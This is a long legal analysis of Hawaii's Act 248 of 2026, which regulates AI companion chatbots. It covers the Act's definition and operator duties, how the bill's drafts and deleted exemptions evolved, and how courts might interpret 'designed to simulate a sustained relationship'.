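# What Counts as an "AI Companion" under Hawaii's Act 248

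## What does Hawaii's Act 248 regulate, and how does it define an AI companion?

Act 248 of 2026, the Artificial Intelligence Disclosure and Safety Act, is a Hawaii consumer-protection law on AI companions, which are roughly chatbots built to act as a user's friend, partner or confidant. The Act places duties on operators, the people and companies that develop these systems and make them available to the public. Operators must prepare for conversations about suicide, tell people in some circumstances that they are talking to software, and follow stricter rules for users they know are children. The maker of a product that falls outside the Act's definition of "AI companion" has no duties under the Act, even if the product sounds human.

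Both chambers of the legislature passed the bill, Senate Bill 3001, on May 6, 2026. Governor Josh Green signed it on July 14, and it took effect the same day. The enacted text, the Hawaii State Legislature's *Relating to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), adds one section to part I of chapter 481B of the Hawaii Revised Statutes. Any violation of that section counts as an unfair or deceptive act or practice under section 480-2, an existing consumer-protection provision. Operators had to comply immediately, except that their annual reports to the state health department begin in 2028.

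### The concern about children

Lawmakers were mainly concerned about children. In the Act's opening findings, the legislature expressed concern about chatbots that simulate emotion or companionship in ways that may confuse or harm minors, features such as gamification that prolong conversations, minors who seek mental health guidance beyond a chatbot's purpose or ability, and exposure to sexualized content or encouragement of self-harm. It also cited a New Mexico trial in which a jury found the social media company Meta liable in March 2026 for misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms and ordered it to pay $375 million.

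A local case that the findings omit helped bring about the bill. On January 14, 2026, Senator Jarrett Keohokalole, who chairs the Senate Committee on Commerce and Consumer Protection, opened a briefing with screenshots that a mother had given his office. They showed her 12-year-old daughter's conversations on Character.AI, a service on which people role-play with AI characters. Keohokalole said that one character persistently pursued the girl for a romantic relationship and that another, based on an anime character, played a jealous and physically aggressive boyfriend, according to the Hawaii news site Civil Beat's transcript of the briefing, *Senate Standing Committee on Commerce and Consumer Protection* (2026). The girl had apparently entered an adult age when she registered. She also told the chatbot that she was a child, and it continued anyway, according to Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *Legislators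 consider adding protections for children interacting with AI chatbots* (2026). Civil Beat's *State Lawmakers Want To Protect Hawaiʻi Kids From AI Chatbots* (2026) reported that Keohokalole promised at the briefing to introduce legislation.

Justin Lai, an educational technologist at the Hawaii School for Girls at La Pietra, also spoke that morning. He told the committee that people use chatbots either instrumentally, to get work done, or relationally, as if they were talking to a person. Character.AI markets itself for relational use. But Lai said users can prompt many of the big general-purpose chatbots into something similar, even though their makers have not tuned them for it. A legislature that wants to regulate companions but not other chatbots therefore has to choose whether to define companions by what their makers designed them for or by how people use them, and Hawaii's legislature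 chose design.

### The parts of the definition

The definition of an AI companion, near the end of the new section, has three parts: a kind of technology, a design purpose, and a list of features that serve that purpose.

The system must use "artificial intelligence, generative artificial intelligence, or emotional recognition algorithms". The Act defines only the first term, artificial intelligence, as any engineered or machine-based system, whatever its degree of autonomy, that can, for stated or implied objectives, "infer from the input it receives" how to produce outputs that can affect a physical or virtual environment. This definition is very broad and covers both a language model, which infers an output each time it continues a text, and a spam filter. Almost the only chatbot with a good case for exclusion is one that follows a fixed script, with a preset answer for each button, because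 it arguably infers nothing.

The other two terms probably add little. In its findings, the legislature used "generative artificial intelligence" for systems that can produce text, images, audio, video and interactive dialogue, which already count as artificial intelligence under the definition. "Emotional recognition algorithms" would ordinarily mean software that estimates a person's mood from words, voice or face. This term might cover a device that detects feelings by fixed rules and so falls outside the first term, but probably few products would be covered only for that reason.

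The requirement that narrows the definition most is that the system's makers must have designed it "to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship with a user". Because "human or human-like" describes the relationship, an app whose character is openly a robot or a talking fox can still simulate such a relationship. The definition does not require that anyone mistake the character for a human. The Act defines a user as someone who "has or generates an account or profile to use an AI companion". The maker of a chatbot that anyone can talk to without an account or profile could therefore argue that it does not simulate a relationship with a "user".

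"Designed to simulate" most sensibly describes the system as a whole, whichever technology it uses. The sentence's grammar is loose enough that the phrase could describe only the nearest words, "emotional recognition algorithms", but courts are unlikely to accept that reading because it would make every system that used artificial intelligence an AI companion, including spam filters.

The system must simulate the relationship "by" doing the following:

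1. It retains information on earlier interactions or sessions and on the user's preferences, in order to personalize the interaction and "facilitate ongoing engagement".
2. It asks "unprompted or unsolicited emotion-based questions" that go beyond a direct response to what the user typed.
3. It sustains an ongoing dialogue on "matters personal to the user".

The word "and" joins the last two of the three items. A companion app that shows all three might remember that a user's father is in the hospital, start the next evening's chat by asking how she is coping, and keep talking with her about the family for weeks.

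The definition has no minimum number of users and no revenue threshold, and it does not depend on whether the operator charges for the product. It also does not require conversation to be the product's main function, although a broader term in earlier drafts did. The user's age does not matter either, so a product that only adults use can be an AI companion despite the legislature's concern with minors. Several of the duties protect adults as much as children.

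### What operators must do

The operator of an AI companion has these duties:

- to give clear and conspicuous notice that the companion is AI and not human, if a reasonable person interacting with it would be led to think otherwise;
- to adopt a protocol for prompts about suicide or self-harm, including reasonable efforts to refer the user to a crisis service, and to use "evidence-based methods" for measuring the risk;
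- not to cause or program the companion to present itself as designed to provide professional mental or behavioral health care;
- to take reasonable measures against the companion passing for human with someone who is seeking or receiving crisis help, and against its encouraging a user to seriously injure another person;
- for known minors, to disclose that the companion is AI, either in a disclaimer that stays on screen or at the start of each session and again at least hourly, with a reminder to take a break;
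- also for known minors, to offer no rewards at unpredictable intervals to increase engagement, to allow no outputs that discourage the user from leaving, to take reasonable measures against sexually explicit or objectifying output, and to provide tools for managing screen time and account settings;
- from January 1, 2028, to report each year to the health department's behavioral health administration on its crisis protocols and the number of referrals it made, without any personal information about users.

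Some of these duties apply only in certain cases. If the appearance and manner of the app with the openly robotic character leave no reasonable person in doubt that it is an AI, the operator does not have to give adults the general notice. The operator must still have a crisis protocol, file the annual report, and follow the rule against posing as professional care, because these requirements apply to every app that meets the definition of an AI companion.

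Short accounts of the Act tend to omit these conditions. The Act requires break reminders only for known minors, and an operator can avoid them even then by choosing the permanent disclaimer. Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *Green approves bills that crack down on artificial intelligence* (2026) mentions neither limit, and says that operators must disclose when users are interacting with AI and must encourage breaks during long conversations. For adults, the Act requires disclosure only where a reasonable person would be misled. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), a comparison by three DLA Piper lawyers, omits this condition and includes Hawaii among twelve states that all require providers to tell users they are communicating with an AI system.

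The extra rules for minors apply when the operator knows, or has "reasonable certainty", that a user is under eighteen. Operators have no duty to find out a user's age. Tobey and colleagues point out that Colorado and Georgia do require providers to use commercially reasonable methods to estimate it, although Georgia limits the duty to cases where it is proportionate to the risk of sexually explicit content. Hawaii's legislature wrote in its findings that regulation should avoid making companies collect identity documents.

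In the case of the 12-year-old, her registration would have told the operator that she was an adult, but what she later told the chatbot suggested she was not. The Act does not settle whether a line typed into a chat gives the operator knowledge or reasonable certainty of a user's age. A company could answer that none of its staff read the line, or that a stated age may be part of the fiction in a role-play. But an AI companion by definition retains information about its users to personalize the conversation, and an operator whose system stores a girl's age and uses it to shape replies would have trouble claiming not to know it. The argument against the company seems the better one where the system has kept the information, and it is weaker where the remark was made once and not kept.

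The Act also leaves "reasonable measures" undefined. Colorado uses the same phrase, and on August 11, 2026, its attorney general proposed rules listing factors the office would consider, including how effective the available safeguards are and how well the company tests and monitors its product. Tobey and colleagues expect that regulators and courts elsewhere may borrow from the final version. These factors concern how well a company has carried out its duties and don't help determine whether its product is an AI companion.

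### No exempt products

Of the twelve state laws that Tobey and colleagues compared, only Hawaii's has no exceptions for chatbots that serve business purposes or some other narrow function, such as a limited feature of a video game. The Act has two provisions that protect certain companies, but neither excludes any kind of product from the definition of an AI companion. An app store or search engine does not become an operator merely by providing access to an AI companion, and a model developer (a company whose AI model another company builds into its own product) is not liable for that other company's violations.

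In the other eleven states, a retailer with a customer-service bot can rely on an exception if one fits. In Hawaii, it can rely only on the definition, so it would have to argue that the bot was not designed to simulate a sustained relationship or that it does not do the things on the list.

The missing exceptions may matter less than they first appear to, because an exception affects only products that the definition would otherwise cover. Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska start with a much wider definition, covering any bot that "simulates human conversation and interaction". Without exceptions, that would include nearly every customer-service bot in use. Hawaii's definition is narrower, so its legislature had less to exclude. The missing exceptions could still cause problems for products near the edge of the definition, such as a general assistant that remembers its users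 or a wellness app that asks how they feel.

Official descriptions of the law are a poor guide to which chatbots it covers. When the bill passed, the state House's majority party announced consumer protections for "conversational artificial intelligence services" in Hawai'i House Democrats' *Hawaiʻi State Legislature Passes SB3001 CD1*. That phrase would cover most chatbots, but it does not appear in the text the legislature had just approved. The Office of the Governor of Hawaiʻi's *Gov. Green Signs Legislation to Support Kūpuna Care and Strengthen AI Protection* (2026) also begins with conversational AI in general, but it correctly places the duties on operators of AI companions. Even the Act's statement of purpose refers to "conversational and companion-style artificial intelligence systems". A court might consult that statement if it found a word in the definition unclear, but the statement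 imposes no duties, and the Act does not cover conversational chatbots that are not AI companions.

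## How did the legislature arrive at this definition?

Negotiators from both chambers added the term "AI companion" to Senate Bill 3001 on April 29, 2026, a week before the final votes. It replaced "conversational artificial intelligence services", a much wider class. For its first two months, the bill also listed kinds of products that did not count as such services, but a House committee deleted the list in March. Neither the committee nor the negotiators explained their decisions in their reports.

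When a Hawaii legislative committee amends a bill, it issues a new draft, labeled S.D. in the Senate and H.D. in the House. If the two chambers pass different versions, a conference committee with members from both writes a conference draft, or C.D. Civil Beat's *SB 3001* (2026), a page that collects the bill's texts, votes and reports, lists the dates of the seven versions.

| Version | Date in 2026 | What the bill covered | Exemptions |
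|---|---|---|---|
| As introduced | January 23 | Conversational AI services, including those built into other platforms | Six |
| Senate Draft 1 | February 19 | Conversational AI services | Six |
| Senate Draft 2 | March 6 | Conversational AI services | Six |
| House Draft 1 | March 20 | Conversational AI services | Seven |
| House Draft 2 | March 30 | Conversational AI services | None |
| House Draft 3 | April 8 | Conversational AI services | None |
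| Conference draft | April 29 | AI companions | None |

### Six exemptions in the Senate

In the Hawaii State Legislature's first text of the bill, a conversational AI service was software open to the general public that "primarily simulates human conversation and interaction" through text, images or sound. The definition then exempted six kinds of product:

- products that their makers design and market mainly for developers or researchers;
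- features within other software that is not itself a conversational AI service;
- products designed to give output on "a narrow and discrete topic";
- products that their makers design and market mainly for commercial use by businesses;
- smart speakers and voice assistants for consumer electronics;
- systems that a business uses only internally.

This first text contradicted itself. It expressly covered a chatbot "integrated into" a social media platform but exempted features within other software. My AI, the chatbot inside the messaging app Snapchat, fit both descriptions. In February, two Senate committees resolved the contradiction in Senate Draft 1 by deleting the words about integration and keeping the exemption, so that version of the bill favored the platforms.

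The committees described this in their report as "clarifying" the definition. They gave only general reasons for their amendments, saying they were needed to remove some vague and duplicative provisions, "refine definitions" and align the bill with similar laws in other states. They also noted testimony that the bill might face a constitutional challenge as an attempt to regulate speech.

Senate Draft 1 also changed who counts as a user. The January text had included anyone who used a service "as a guest or through a temporary account". The committees deleted those words and left only people with an account or profile, which is still the rule in the Act. They called this a clarification too, but it narrowed the definition. The deletion strengthens the argument that a chatbot open to anyone without an account has no "users".

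In Senate Draft 2, the Judiciary Committee extended some data-protection rules from minors to all users but did not change the definition of a conversational AI service. The full Senate passed that version 25 to 0 on March 10.

### The objection to exempting built-in chatbots

In the House, the Committee on Economic Development and Technology first added a seventh exemption. The Hawaii State Legislature's House Draft 1 exempts systems that a business uses solely for customer service or strictly to tell people about its products and services and their own accounts. Many such bots were probably exempt already, either as features of a company's website or app or because they dealt with a narrow topic, but under the new clause their makers would not have to argue that those exemptions applied. In the Hawaii State Legislature's *Stand. Com. Rep. No. 1269-26* (2026), the committee recorded only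 that it had amended the definition.

Some testimony on House Draft 1, including a statement by Mick Tobin, reproduces the older list of six and omits the customer-service clause. Tobin co-founded the Young People's Alliance, a youth-led group that represents 2,400 students on 72 campuses. He still made the most detailed case against the exemptions in the testimony that the Hawaii State Legislature (2026) published for a March 24 hearing of the House Committee on Consumer Protection and Commerce.

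Tobin objected to the exemption for features within other software. He argued that Snapchat could escape the bill by saying that My AI is just a feature of a social media app, and that Meta could say the same of Meta AI inside Instagram. He wrote that Snapchat pins My AI to the top of every teenager's chat list, that users cannot remove it, and that it remembers conversations between sessions. Children "treat it like a friend", he said, and he saw no reason for a law on AI companions to give it special privileges.

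Jai Jaisimha, co-founder of the Seattle AI accountability nonprofit Transparency Coalition, raised the same objection. He told the committee that the exemption would cover Google's Gemini and Meta AI, both of which he said had featured in well-publicized cases of harm.

The argument is strong for My AI, which is clearly a feature inside an app with another purpose. It is only partly right about Gemini. The exemption would have covered Gemini where Google builds it into other software, such as an email program, but not Gemini's own app and website.

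Tobin also suspected that the exemption had come from the industry. He linked to reporting by Transformer, a publication about AI, on similar bills in six states. He inferred that somebody had coordinated the bills and thought companies like Google were likely behind the wording. Coordination is plausible. Until April, Hawaii's definition had the same core phrase as the broad definitions in Colorado and four other states, so the drafters probably shared a source. But the shared wording does not show who wrote it, because states often copy one another and the Senate committees had said that they wanted parity with other states' laws.

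Google's public position does not settle the matter either. Committee reports list the company as a supporter at four of the bill's five committee stages, the last of them on April 1, when the bill no longer had any exemptions. Google's support evidently did not depend on the exemptions, though it could still have wanted changes to the bill.

### The House removes the exemptions

The Consumer Protection and Commerce Committee voted 11 to 0 on the day of the hearing to amend the bill. In House Draft 2, the definition of a conversational AI service ends after its first sentence, and all seven exemptions are gone. The committee's report, *Stand. Com. Rep. No. 1484-26* (Hawaii State Legislature, 2026), describes this as deleting "the explicit exemption for certain applications, web interfaces, or computer programs" but gives no reason for the change.

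The testimony about built-in chatbots probably prompted the change, since the committee was clearly working from that day's submissions. Tobin had asked it to copy protections for minors from House Bill 1782, and House Draft 2 contains them almost word for word. The committee also made several drafting changes that the state's Office of Consumer Protection had requested. Tobin and Jaisimha both asked it to give families a right to sue, but it instead strengthened the clause that ruled out private lawsuits.

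The testimony explains at most one of the seven deletions. Neither man had argued against exempting customer-service bots, voice assistants or tools for developers. The committee may have wanted to cover those products, or it may have found it simpler to delete the whole list and let later negotiations restore what was needed. The committee's report lends some support to the second possibility. It moved the bill's effective date to July 1, 3000, "to encourage further discussion", which suggests the committee did not expect its draft to become law unchanged.

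The report is also an imperfect record of witnesses' positions. It lists the Young People's Alliance among the bill's supporters, but Tobin wrote in his statement that he strongly opposed the bill unless the committee amended it.

Without exemptions, the definition covered nearly any public chatbot whose main function was conversation, including a bank's or airline's support bot. It excluded most internal company tools because the service had to be accessible to the general public. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, objected to very similar language in House Bill 1782. CCIA (2026) called that definition open-ended and subjective, and warned that it could cover customer-service chatbots, productivity tools with a conversational interface, and wellness apps that respond to users' goals or progress. This objection applied less to House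 Bill 1782 than to Senate Bill 3001, because the Senate's drafts of the House bill exempted bots that a business used solely for customer service, and by April the Senate bill did not.

CCIA also opposed Senate Bill 3001 when the bill reached the House Committee on Judiciary and Hawaiian Affairs on April 1, as did the Entertainment Software Association, which represents video game companies. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Stand. Com. Rep. No. 1829-26* (2026) lists Google as supporting the bill, and the wireless trade group CTIA and the cable company Charter Communications as offering comments. The committee restored none of the exemptions. Its draft, the Hawaii State Legislature's House Draft 3, kept the broad term and added definitions of "emotional attachment", "emotional dependency", "romantic relationship" and "sexual relationship". These definitions explained the restrictions for minors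 but did not narrow the class of products. The House passed the draft on April 14. Two days later the Senate disagreed with the amendments, and the bill went to conference.

### The other bill on companions

The negotiators could also draw on House Bill 1782, a bill to protect minors that had used the term "AI companion system" since January. The bill's original text defined this as a conversational AI service "designed, marketed, or optimized" for ongoing social or emotional interaction, by simulating companionship, emotional support or relational attachment.

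The word "or" made this definition broad, because a chatbot would have qualified if its company either advertised it as a friend or tuned it for emotional interaction. Act 248 refers only to design. Marketing can still be evidence of what a company designed its product to do, but it is not a separate way to qualify.

The Senate narrowed the House bill's definition on April 10. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Relating to Artificial Intelligence for the Protection of Minors* (2026), the last draft of House Bill 1782, defined a companion system as one that is designed to simulate ongoing, personalized interaction between people, retains or refers to earlier interactions, and is marketed or intended for social, emotional or companionship purposes.

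The first two conditions resemble parts of Act 248. The third has no counterpart there, and it would have helped the maker of a general assistant (a chatbot offered for many tasks) more than anything in the Act does. Such a company could have cited its advertising to argue that it sold a tool for work and study, whereas under the Act it has to argue about the system's design and features.

The companion definition mattered less in House Bill 1782 than it does in Act 248, because most of the bill's duties applied to conversational AI services and companion systems alike. A general assistant outside the companion definition could still have to disclose to minors that it was an AI, prevent sexual content and direct users in crisis to help. The exemptions mattered more as a result, because they applied to the definition of a conversational AI service. Every companion system had to meet that definition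 first, so an exempt product was outside both.

House Bill 1782 never became law. Civil Beat's *HB 1782* (2026) lists its status as "Failed" and its last step as an April 23 notice that the House had appointed negotiators. The negotiators on Senate Bill 3001 were scheduled to meet for the first time the next day. Much of House Bill 1782's opening section then reappeared in the Senate bill.

### The conference draft

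The conference committee met from April 24 to April 29. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Conference Committee Rep* (2026) lists seventeen amendments. One replaced "conversational artificial intelligence services" with "AI companion" throughout. Another deleted the definition of the old term and the definitions of emotional attachment and dependency that the House had added three weeks earlier. A third inserted the new definition, in wording close to that of New York's law on AI companions. The report describes an AI companion as a system that simulates a sustained relationship "by taking certain actions", but does not name the actions.

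The committee did not say why it wanted a different class of products, and it did not mention exemptions. Its general finding was that AI which "mimics human empathy" can deceive vulnerable people, nearly the same explanation the Senate Judiciary Committee had given in March for a bill about chatbots in general. The committee's report also leaves out an amendment to the definition of "operator", from a person who develops "or" makes a product available to one who develops "and" makes it available. An omission from the report is therefore poor evidence that a change was unimportant or accidental.

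The new definition is much narrower than the old one overall. A chatbot that answers questions about airline baggage could meet the old definition because it primarily simulates conversation, but it is not designed to simulate a sustained relationship, as the new one requires. The new definition is wider in two respects. Conversation need not be the product's main function, and the system itself need not be accessible to the general public, although an operator must still make it available to the public. A fitness app with a character that befriends its user might have fallen outside House Draft 3 because the app mainly tracks exercise, but the Act could cover it.

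The committee also removed most of the restrictions that the House had copied from House Bill 1782, such as the one on suggesting to minors that a chatbot could have a romantic relationship with them. It deleted the accompanying proviso, which protected "generic expressions of politeness or encouragement" and neutral assistance. This deletion does little to support an argument that a merely polite chatbot is now an AI companion, because the proviso limited what the rules for minors prohibited and was never part of the definition.

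The late change of term helps explain why Hawai'i House Democrats still used the old one when they announced final passage.

### The sentence missing from the findings

Earlier drafts of Senate Bill 3001 had no findings. The conference committee added them, taking most from House Bill 1782. The paragraph on chatbots that simulate companionship, for instance, is nearly identical in the two bills. That is why the Act's statement of purpose refers to "conversational and companion-style" systems. The phrase was accurate in House Bill 1782, which regulated both kinds, but it looks like a leftover in Act 248.

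The committee left out parts of House Bill 1782. The bill's findings acknowledged AI's benefits for education, accessibility, creativity and innovation, then said that lawmakers were not trying to regulate "general-purpose artificial intelligence tools", software for productivity or enterprise use, or narrowly tailored applications. The enacted text replaces both statements with findings about the New Mexico verdict against Meta and about avoiding the collection of identity documents. The committee also cut a closing phrase about preserving innovation and free expression.

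The omission may mean that the legislature was unwilling to promise that general assistants were outside the law. Its members had heard concerns about ChatGPT, a general assistant. Imua Alliance, a Hawaii group that campaigns against sexual exploitation, told the March 24 hearing about a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT had coached a teenager on methods of self-harm. Jaisimha cited figures from OpenAI, ChatGPT's maker, showing that 0.15 percent of its users, or 1.2 million people, had signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot.

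But the sentence may simply have become unnecessary. It was needed in House Bill 1782 to reassure companies that would otherwise have had to comply with most of the bill's duties. Once the negotiators limited Senate Bill 3001 to systems designed to simulate a sustained relationship, most general-purpose software was outside the bill even without the sentence.

The sentence also gave companies limited assurance, because its final words, "that do not pose a material risk of harm to minors", are ambiguous. They may describe only the last item in the sentence, the narrowly tailored applications, or every item. If they describe every item, the legislature was disclaiming only general-purpose tools that posed no such risk, and a company would still have had to show that its assistant was one of them.

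The omission therefore removes an argument that makers of general assistants could have used, but a court would be going too far if it treated the missing sentence as a decision to regulate every assistant. The same negotiators had just replaced a term that covered nearly all assistants with one that requires a simulated relationship.

### The deleted exemptions as evidence

A court would normally start from the Act's words and turn to the drafts only if it found those words unclear. It should ignore the short descriptions attached to each draft, because the legislature states beneath them that they are not "evidence of legislative intent". The drafts themselves are better evidence, and companies and regulators are most likely to dispute the deleted exemptions.

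In March, the House removed an exemption for customer-service bots that an earlier draft had included. The bill's definition then covered systems that primarily simulate conversation. The final definition covers systems designed to simulate a sustained relationship, and nobody in the official reports considered whether customer-service bots fit it. A regulator could argue that the removal shows the legislature meant the law to cover these bots, but it doesn't clearly show that, because the definition later changed. The conference committee started from a House draft that already had no exemptions, and after narrowing the term, it may have thought there was nothing left to exempt.

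Alternatively, the chambers may have traded concessions. The Senate had voted unanimously for a bill with exemptions, the House had passed one without them, and the final definition covered a smaller class of products with no exemptions. That would be an ordinary compromise, but no conference document describes it as one.

The legislative history makes it hard for a company to claim an unwritten exemption. Suppose a store's customer service bot was designed to simulate a relationship by remembering customers, asking how they are feeling and keeping up a conversation about their lives. The store could not avoid the Act by saying that it uses the bot only for customer service, because the legislature had a clause exempting bots used only for that purpose and did not enact it.

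The evidence is clearest for chatbots built into larger platforms. Witnesses told a House committee that one exemption would cover My AI and Meta AI. The committee deleted the exemption within days, and no later draft restored it. A social media company whose chatbot otherwise meets the definition would find it very hard to persuade a court that the Act excludes the chatbot because it is only a feature of another app.

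## When is a system designed to simulate a sustained relationship?

A company that wants its product outside Act 248 has no exemption to rely on, so it has to argue that the product doesn't meet the definition. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Disclosure and Safety Act* (2026) begins that definition with three technologies and then a purpose. Almost any modern chatbot uses one of the technologies, so most disputes will concern the purpose.

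### The technology clause

The Act does not define "emotional recognition algorithms." New York's law on AI companions, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700*, defines a matching term as artificial intelligence that detects and interprets human emotional signals in text, audio or video. These signals include the sentiment of a message, the sound of a voice, facial movements and gait. A companion app might use such software to label a message as sad before the chatbot writes its reply.

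If a Hawaii court borrowed New York's meaning of emotion recognition algorithms, the term would add nothing, because every such algorithm would already be artificial intelligence. Emotion recognition is only one of three alternatives, so a companion can meet the definition without analyzing anyone's mood. Flagging angry callers is not enough by itself to bring a call-center tool within the definition.

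The definition's reach depends partly on whether "designed" describes the underlying AI model or the whole system. Suppose a company takes another firm's general-purpose model, gives it a name and a romantic personality, and adds a memory. The personality and memory count as part of the design if "designed" describes the whole system. If it describes only the model, the company could argue that the model's developer built it for every kind of task.

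The Act's structure favors considering the whole system when deciding whether it is a companion. The clause that protects model developers distinguishes their models from "an artificial intelligence system developed by a third party" to provide a companion. It would make little sense to treat the finished system as the third party's work there and then ignore that work when classifying the system. The list of features also fits a whole system better, since an algorithm that recognizes moods does not by itself ask questions or keep up a dialogue.

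### Intention and function

"Designed to simulate" can refer to the makers' intention, in which case a system is an AI companion only if its makers set out to simulate a relationship. It can also refer to the product's function, in which case a court infers the purpose from how the product is built and normally behaves, whatever the makers say about it. The choice of reading would matter if a company said its product was a journaling tool, but the product had a face and a first name and told users that it missed them.

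Several parts of the Act support the function reading. One rule for minors forbids unpredictable rewards given "with the intent to" increase engagement, so the drafters stated an intent requirement where they wanted one. The findings criticize systems "designed with inadequate safeguards for minors". Few companies intend their safeguards to be inadequate, so "designed" in that phrase must describe how the systems were built.

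The law's enforcement scheme also suggests that the definition does not require proof of intent. Senate Draft 2 of the bill barred operators from "knowingly or intentionally" causing a chatbot to pose as professional mental health care. On April 1, the state's Office of Consumer Protection asked a House committee to delete those words, because section 480-2 does not require proof of intent and the extra burden would make enforcement harder. House Draft 3 omitted them, and so does the Act. The change concerned one duty and predated the current definition. Still, it would be odd if a regulator had to prove intent to show that the Act applied but not to show a violation.

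Ordinary English supports the intention reading, since people rarely say that something was designed to do what nobody planned. The drafting record does not settle the question. The Hawaii Department of the Attorney General (2026) advised the same committee that a rule against techniques "intended to foster" emotional dependency was redundant beside a more detailed rule against techniques "designed to foster" it. That advice gives the intention reading some support, because it assumes the two phrases mean much the same thing. But in the final draft of House Bill 1782, the failed companion bill, the Hawaii State Legislature required a companion system to be designed to simulate personal interaction and also to be "marketed or intended" for companionship, which suggests that design and intention were separate things.

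### What courts have made of "designed for use"

The closest Hawaii decision is a criminal case about drug paraphernalia. Sun Na Lee, who owned a convenience store in Waipahu, sold glass pipes to an undercover officer five times in 1989 and 1990. According to the officer, when he asked for a "meth pipe", she told him to call them incense burners, and they came with directions for burning incense. A jury convicted her under a state law that defined paraphernalia as items "used, intended for use, or designed for use" with illegal drugs.

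In *State v. Sun Na Lee* (1993), the Hawaii Supreme Court ordered a new trial. The jury instructions would have allowed a conviction merely because the pipes' supplier had designed them for drugs. The court held that the prosecution had to prove Lee's own intent, and that an object's features were only evidence of that intent. It adopted an Idaho court's explanation that "designed for use" meant the defendant had "designed an item with the intent that it be used with illegal drugs".

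A year later, in *Posters 'N' Things, Ltd. v. United States* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court took the opposite view of the same phrase in a federal statute. Following one of its earlier decisions, the Court read the phrase as referring to the manufacturer's design, whatever a shop or its customers intended. An item qualified if people principally used it with drugs because of features the manufacturer had given it. The Court's example was a bong, which could hold flowers, though that would be a contrived use.

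An operator would cite *Lee*, since it comes from the state's highest court, but the case is a weaker guide to Act 248 than it first appears:

- Lee faced felony charges, and the court relied on the intent requirement to reject her claim that the statute was unconstitutionally vague. Act 248 is a civil law, and courts usually tolerate more vagueness in civil laws.
- The paraphernalia statute told courts to consider a person's statements and intentions. Congress left those factors out of the federal statute, which was one reason the U.S. Supreme Court applied an objective test to it. Act 248 lists things that a system does, not anyone's state of mind.
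- Lee sold pipes that another company had supplied. An operator under Act 248 must have developed the companion as well as made it available, so a court need not worry about punishing a shopkeeper for someone else's design.

A Hawaii court would therefore probably look first at the product and treat the makers' aims as further evidence. Starting with the makers' aims instead would usually lead to the same result. Even under *Lee*, a jury may infer intent from an object's features, and a company that gave its chatbot a girlfriend's personality would struggle to convince a jury that it hadn't meant to simulate a relationship.

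### Evidence of design

The same materials are useful on both readings, but for different reasons.

| Evidence | On the intention reading | On the function reading |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing | An advertisement promising a friend comes close to an admission | It shows the use the maker expected, but matters less than the product's behavior |
| Persona settings, such as a name, character and tone | They show that someone chose to give the system a personality | A default persona matters more than one a user writes |
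| System instructions, the standing text a model receives before a conversation | An instruction to act as a devoted friend is direct proof | The instruction is part of how the product works |
| Training aims | Rewarding a model for affection suggests a purpose | They matter mainly through the behavior they produce |
| Internal documents | Plans and test results may be the best evidence available | They help show whether a behavior was an accident |

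Marketing is the easiest evidence to find, but it is easily overrated. In *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*, the law firm Fenwick says New York's law imposes obligations on companies whose AI systems are "marketed as 'companions'". Hawaii's similar definition does not mention marketing, so a company cannot escape it by dropping the word "companion" from its advertisements, and advertising a spreadsheet assistant as "friendly" does not make it an AI companion.

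Evidence of design can also favor the maker. In testimony for the March 24 hearing, Google told lawmakers that it had developed Gemini to help prevent "the simulation of human-like relationships", wording very close to the Act's. Google described this as a protection for users under eighteen, so the statement is weaker evidence of how Gemini is supposed to treat adults. Wherever the safeguard applies, the statement would be strong evidence for Google on the intention reading, but on the function reading a court would also want to know whether the safeguard works.

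### How long is "sustained"?

The Act does not define "sustained", and the negotiators did not explain it in their conference report. In ordinary use it means kept up over time. The Attorney General's department had suggested defining "emotional attachment" as "a sustained bond that develops through repeated interaction", and House Draft 3 included that definition. The negotiators later deleted it, so it does not control the meaning of the Act, but it is good evidence of how people working on the bill understood the word. A relationship is sustained if it builds from one interaction to the next.

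On that understanding, a chatbot that plays a job interviewer for twenty minutes and then starts over simulates a human encounter but not a sustained relationship. A single conversation that lasts all night is harder to classify. A regulator could argue that each exchange builds on the one before, and the feature concerning memory refers to prior "interactions or user sessions", which may include earlier interactions in the same session. A company could reply that people don't usually call one conversation, however long, a sustained relationship. The company's argument seems better if the system was built to forget everything when the conversation ends.

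"Sustained" describes the relationship the makers designed the system to simulate, not how long a particular user keeps using it. An app built to be a friend for years is still an AI companion if someone deletes it after an evening. A weather service does not simulate a relationship, even if someone checks it every morning for ten years.

### Which relationships count

The definition does not limit "human or human-like relationship" to romance. House Draft 3 separately defined "romantic relationship" and "sexual relationship", but the negotiators deleted both definitions and put the unqualified word "relationship" into the new one. Friendship therefore clearly counts, as do simulated family relationships, such as one with a chatbot that plays a user's late grandmother.

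The rest of the definition suggests that the relationship must be fairly personal, because the system must ask about emotions and talk about matters personal to the user. Read literally, the words would also cover a customer's relationship with a bank teller or a student's with a teacher. A mentor who follows someone's career, asks how she is coping and remembers her worries fits the more personal reading, but an instructor who only tracks her algebra mistakes does not, although both relationships can last for years.

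The better reading of the Act is that a simulated therapeutic relationship can count, although therapy is a harder case because a therapist is not a friend and the relationship has professional limits. It is still a human relationship that usually continues over many sessions and concerns very personal matters. The Act's rule against posing as professional care would also have little purpose if a system that talks like a therapist could never be a companion. A questionnaire that screens for depression and gives a score would not count, because it does not simulate a relationship.

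The system must also simulate its own side of the relationship. Act 248 describes what the system is designed to imitate, so a user's attachment is not part of the definition. An earlier draft of Hawaii's House Bill 1782, by contrast, described the user's feelings when it defined "relational attachment" as "a one-sided emotional bond" that a minor forms with a chatbot.

### When users become attached anyway

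Suppose a company sells an assistant for planning meals and errands. It remembers what its users like, and the company trained it to be warm because testers found a curt version unpleasant. The company never sought to make users emotionally attached to it, but some begin to confide in it. One user says good morning to it every day after her divorce and grieves when an update changes its voice.

The assistant is not an AI companion on the intention reading. It probably isn't one on the function reading either, if it only responds kindly when someone brings up a personal matter. A user cannot turn an assistant into a companion merely by treating it as one, because Act 248 has the word "designed" but not "used". Hawaii's drug paraphernalia law, by contrast, can cover an object because of how someone used it. The law's official annotations record a 2002 decision that let stand a charge over household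 containers, which the defendant said were neither intended nor designed for drugs.

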